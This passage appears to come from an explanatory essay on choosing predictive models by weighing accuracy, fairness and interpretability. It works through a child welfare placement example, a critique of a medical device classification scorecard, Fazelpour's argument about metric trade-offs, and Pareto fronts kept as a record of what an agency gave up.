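The tests imitate how the agency would use the model. The developers train each candidate on records up to a certain date, allow six months for the outcomes to become known, and test it on the children in care at the end of that period. They repeat this at three-month intervals, which gives every candidate a series of scores.

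The agency can help only 100 children, so the practitioners measure accuracy by precision in the top 100, the share of children on the model's list who would have to move without help. They do not use AUC because it measures how well a model ranks all the children. The best model for picking 100 children may not be the best for picking 500.

For fairness, they compare recall between racial groups. Recall is the share of the children who will have to move who are on the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 330 Black children and 220 white children will have to move. A list that includes 33 of these Black children and 22 of these white children has a recall of 10% for both groups. Another list might include 25 of the Black children and 30 of the white children. Both lists have the same precision, 55 out of 100, but the second has a recall of 7.6% for Black children and 13.6% for white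 children.

Interpretability is not quantified, but the agency would favour a more interpretable model if its accuracy and fairness were similar to the alternative's, or perhaps slightly worse. Caseworkers need to see why a child received a particular score so that they can judge whether the programme's services suit the child. Chor and colleagues would accept a post-hoc explanation for this purpose, but Rudin would not.

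The agency then has to combine the scores from different dates, and its method can decide the winner. These precision figures are invented:

| Model | January | April | July | October | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 62% | 60% | 52% | 50% | 56% |
| Points score | 54% | 55% | 55% | 56% | 55% |

If the agency's policies were stable all year, a plain average makes sense, and the forest leads by one point. If the agency changed its placement rules in May, the later results matter more, and the points score leads by 4.5 points on those. Chor and colleagues also suggest penalising models whose results vary a lot, which would favour the points score too. The margin of error for one list of 100 children is about ten points either way, so among hundreds of candidates some will lead by luck.

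Like Karl and colleagues, Chor and colleagues would find the Pareto front before asking anyone to weigh the criteria. They would then offer caseworkers, managers and others a few models from it. The developers would compare the lists of children that these models produce. If two models name mostly the same children, it hardly matters which one the agency picks. If the lists differ, caseworkers can check which children and which inputs make sense, or the agency can combine the models' recommendations. A field trial would follow, perhaps in one region, to see whether caseworkers use the list and whether fewer children have to move.

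The example stops before the agency makes its choice, so it does not show what a real agency would give up for interpretability. Chor and colleagues do mention that Illinois stopped using a proprietary model meant to identify children at risk of serious injury or death, because it rated too many children as high-risk and missed some who came to severe harm. Predictions that poor would have been a good reason to drop an interpretable model as well, although Chor and colleagues present the case as a warning about black boxes.

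### A scorecard for medical devices

Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, trained models to assign medical devices to one of China's three risk classes based on their descriptions. They rated the models on accuracy, interpretability and use of computing resources, using 42,000 records from the Chinese regulator. Class III devices carry the highest risk and face the strictest review.

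| Model | Accuracy | Interpretability (stars out of 5) | Prediction time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional neural network | 88.3% | 3 | 0.003 |
| XGBoost | 86% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Random forest | 84% | 1 | 0.23 |
| Support vector machine (an older type of black box) | 84% | 3 | 83 |
| Logistic regression | 82% | 3 | 0.02 |

Han and colleagues conclude that no model is best on every criterion, and they suggest logistic regression where transparency matters more than accuracy. Their figures do not support that suggestion. The neural network is the most accurate and the fastest of the five models, and none has more stars, so no other model beats it on any criterion. Logistic regression makes sense only if it is easier to understand than the neural network, but the two have the same star rating.

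The star ratings are the researchers' own judgment. They gave five stars to two small language models because these can write out reasons in plain language. However, both models classified fewer than half the devices correctly, and the reasons they give may not match how they reached their answers. The three stars for logistic regression may also be generous. The version that scored 82% apparently used 768 numbers that another language model had computed from each description, so its weights apply to quantities with no plain meaning. Han and colleagues acknowledge this problem for XGBoost and the random forest.

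The neural network's reported accuracy of 88.3% is also inconsistent with its results by class. It correctly identified 39% of Class I devices, 75% of Class II and 83% of Class III. Overall accuracy is the average of these figures weighted by class size, so it cannot be higher than 83%. Either the 88.3% is wrong or it comes from a different test, and XGBoost may actually be the most accurate model.

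The results for each class are more useful to a regulator than the stars. XGBoost recognised 87% of Class III devices and logistic regression 83%, so logistic regression would miss about 40 more of every 1,000 high-risk devices. Logistic regression did better on Class I, recognising 37% against XGBoost's 26%. A regulator worried about dangerous devices might prefer XGBoost, while a company that makes simple ones might prefer logistic regression, to face fewer unnecessary reviews.

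Han and colleagues used a "focus group" of experts made up of GPT-4 agents playing roles such as compliance officer and clinician, and did not ask regulators or companies how they weigh the criteria. The agents' answers favored logistic regression for early screening, but that is not evidence of what people in those jobs would choose.

### Who sets the weights

Many writers would have developers find out which combinations of accuracy, fairness and interpretability are possible, and then have ethicists, officials or the people affected choose among them. In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour argues that this division of work rests on treating a trade-off between measurements of a model as a trade-off between values, the same mistake he sees in the dialysis argument. He gives several reasons why the two trade-offs can differ.

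A metric may poorly represent the value it is meant to capture. One well-known health care model used patients' past spending as a proxy for their medical needs, but spending was an especially unreliable guide to the needs of Black patients. Making such a model fairer may make it less accurate at predicting spending. A better measure of need could make it both fairer and more accurate at predicting what the hospital cares about. Fazelpour therefore thinks a team that faces a trade-off should re-examine its earlier choices before it argues about priorities.

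The child welfare example has a similar weakness. It counts every change of placement as a bad outcome, but Chor and colleagues point out that a child in a harmful foster home needs to move. Changing the weight on precision would not correct for that. They also note that foster carers may experience the programme as extra scrutiny. People who see it as help will worry about children the list misses, and so about recall, while those who see it as a burden will worry about children it includes by mistake, which calls for a different measure of fairness. The agency therefore has to decide whom to consult before it can choose which criteria to weigh.

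Measures of interpretability can fail in the same way. Fazelpour cites a study in which people lost trust in predictions when they saw that a simple decision tree had produced them. A team that chose a simple model to gain users' trust would have given up accuracy without gaining that trust.

The effects of a model's properties also depend on the people and institutions that use it. Like Hatherley and colleagues, Fazelpour argues that a less accurate model can produce better decisions if its users understand it well enough to combine its output with their own knowledge. Fairness is likewise hard to predict from the model alone, because staff biases can offset the model's biases or add to them.

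An update can also raise a model's accuracy while making the decisions based on it worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that routine and unusual cases are equally common, and that a model is right in 95% of routine cases and 85% of unusual ones. A doctor learns to follow it in routine cases and to rely on her own judgment in unusual ones, where she is right 90% of the time. Together they are right in 92.5% of cases. An update then makes the model right in 90% of routine cases and 94% of unusual ones, which raises its overall accuracy from 90% to 92%. If the doctor keeps her old habits, she and the model are now right in only 90% of cases. A hospital could do better with a slightly less accurate update that stayed reliable in the routine cases, where the doctor follows the model.

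Even with these effects, it is not always possible to improve on every criterion at once. A bank that equalises approval rates by lending to more people in a disadvantaged group may lend to some who cannot repay. Their defaults would damage their credit records and could widen the gap the bank wanted to close. Fazelpour accepts that conflicts between values remain and that his approach can reveal new ones. He shows that a trade-off on paper may be avoidable, but not how often it is. An agency that has to choose a model this year may also have no better outcome data.

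### The Pareto front as a record

A Pareto front records which models were available and what the agency gave up, which can be useful even if it does not settle what the agency should value. If the child welfare agency chose the points score in the table above, the record would show that it expected to list, on average, one fewer child in need each month than with the random forest. A family, journalist or court could then ask whether the reasons for the choice were good enough. Amsterdam has no such record for Smart Check because it never built a black-box model for comparison.

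The Pareto front includes only models that somebody trained, so tuning interpretable models less than the others can make the loss of accuracy from choosing one look larger than it is. The record should therefore list all the candidates and how much tuning each received, as well as the outcome they predicted, the dates of the tests and who made the final choice.

A team can use the same record to act on Fazelpour's criticism. The child welfare agency could ask caseworkers to mark which past moves were good for the child, exclude those moves from the outcome the models predict, and recompute the front. If different models then performed better, the agency would need to decide what to predict before debating how much precision to give up. If caseworkers in the field trial ignored half of the names on the list, the agency could check the record for other models to try.
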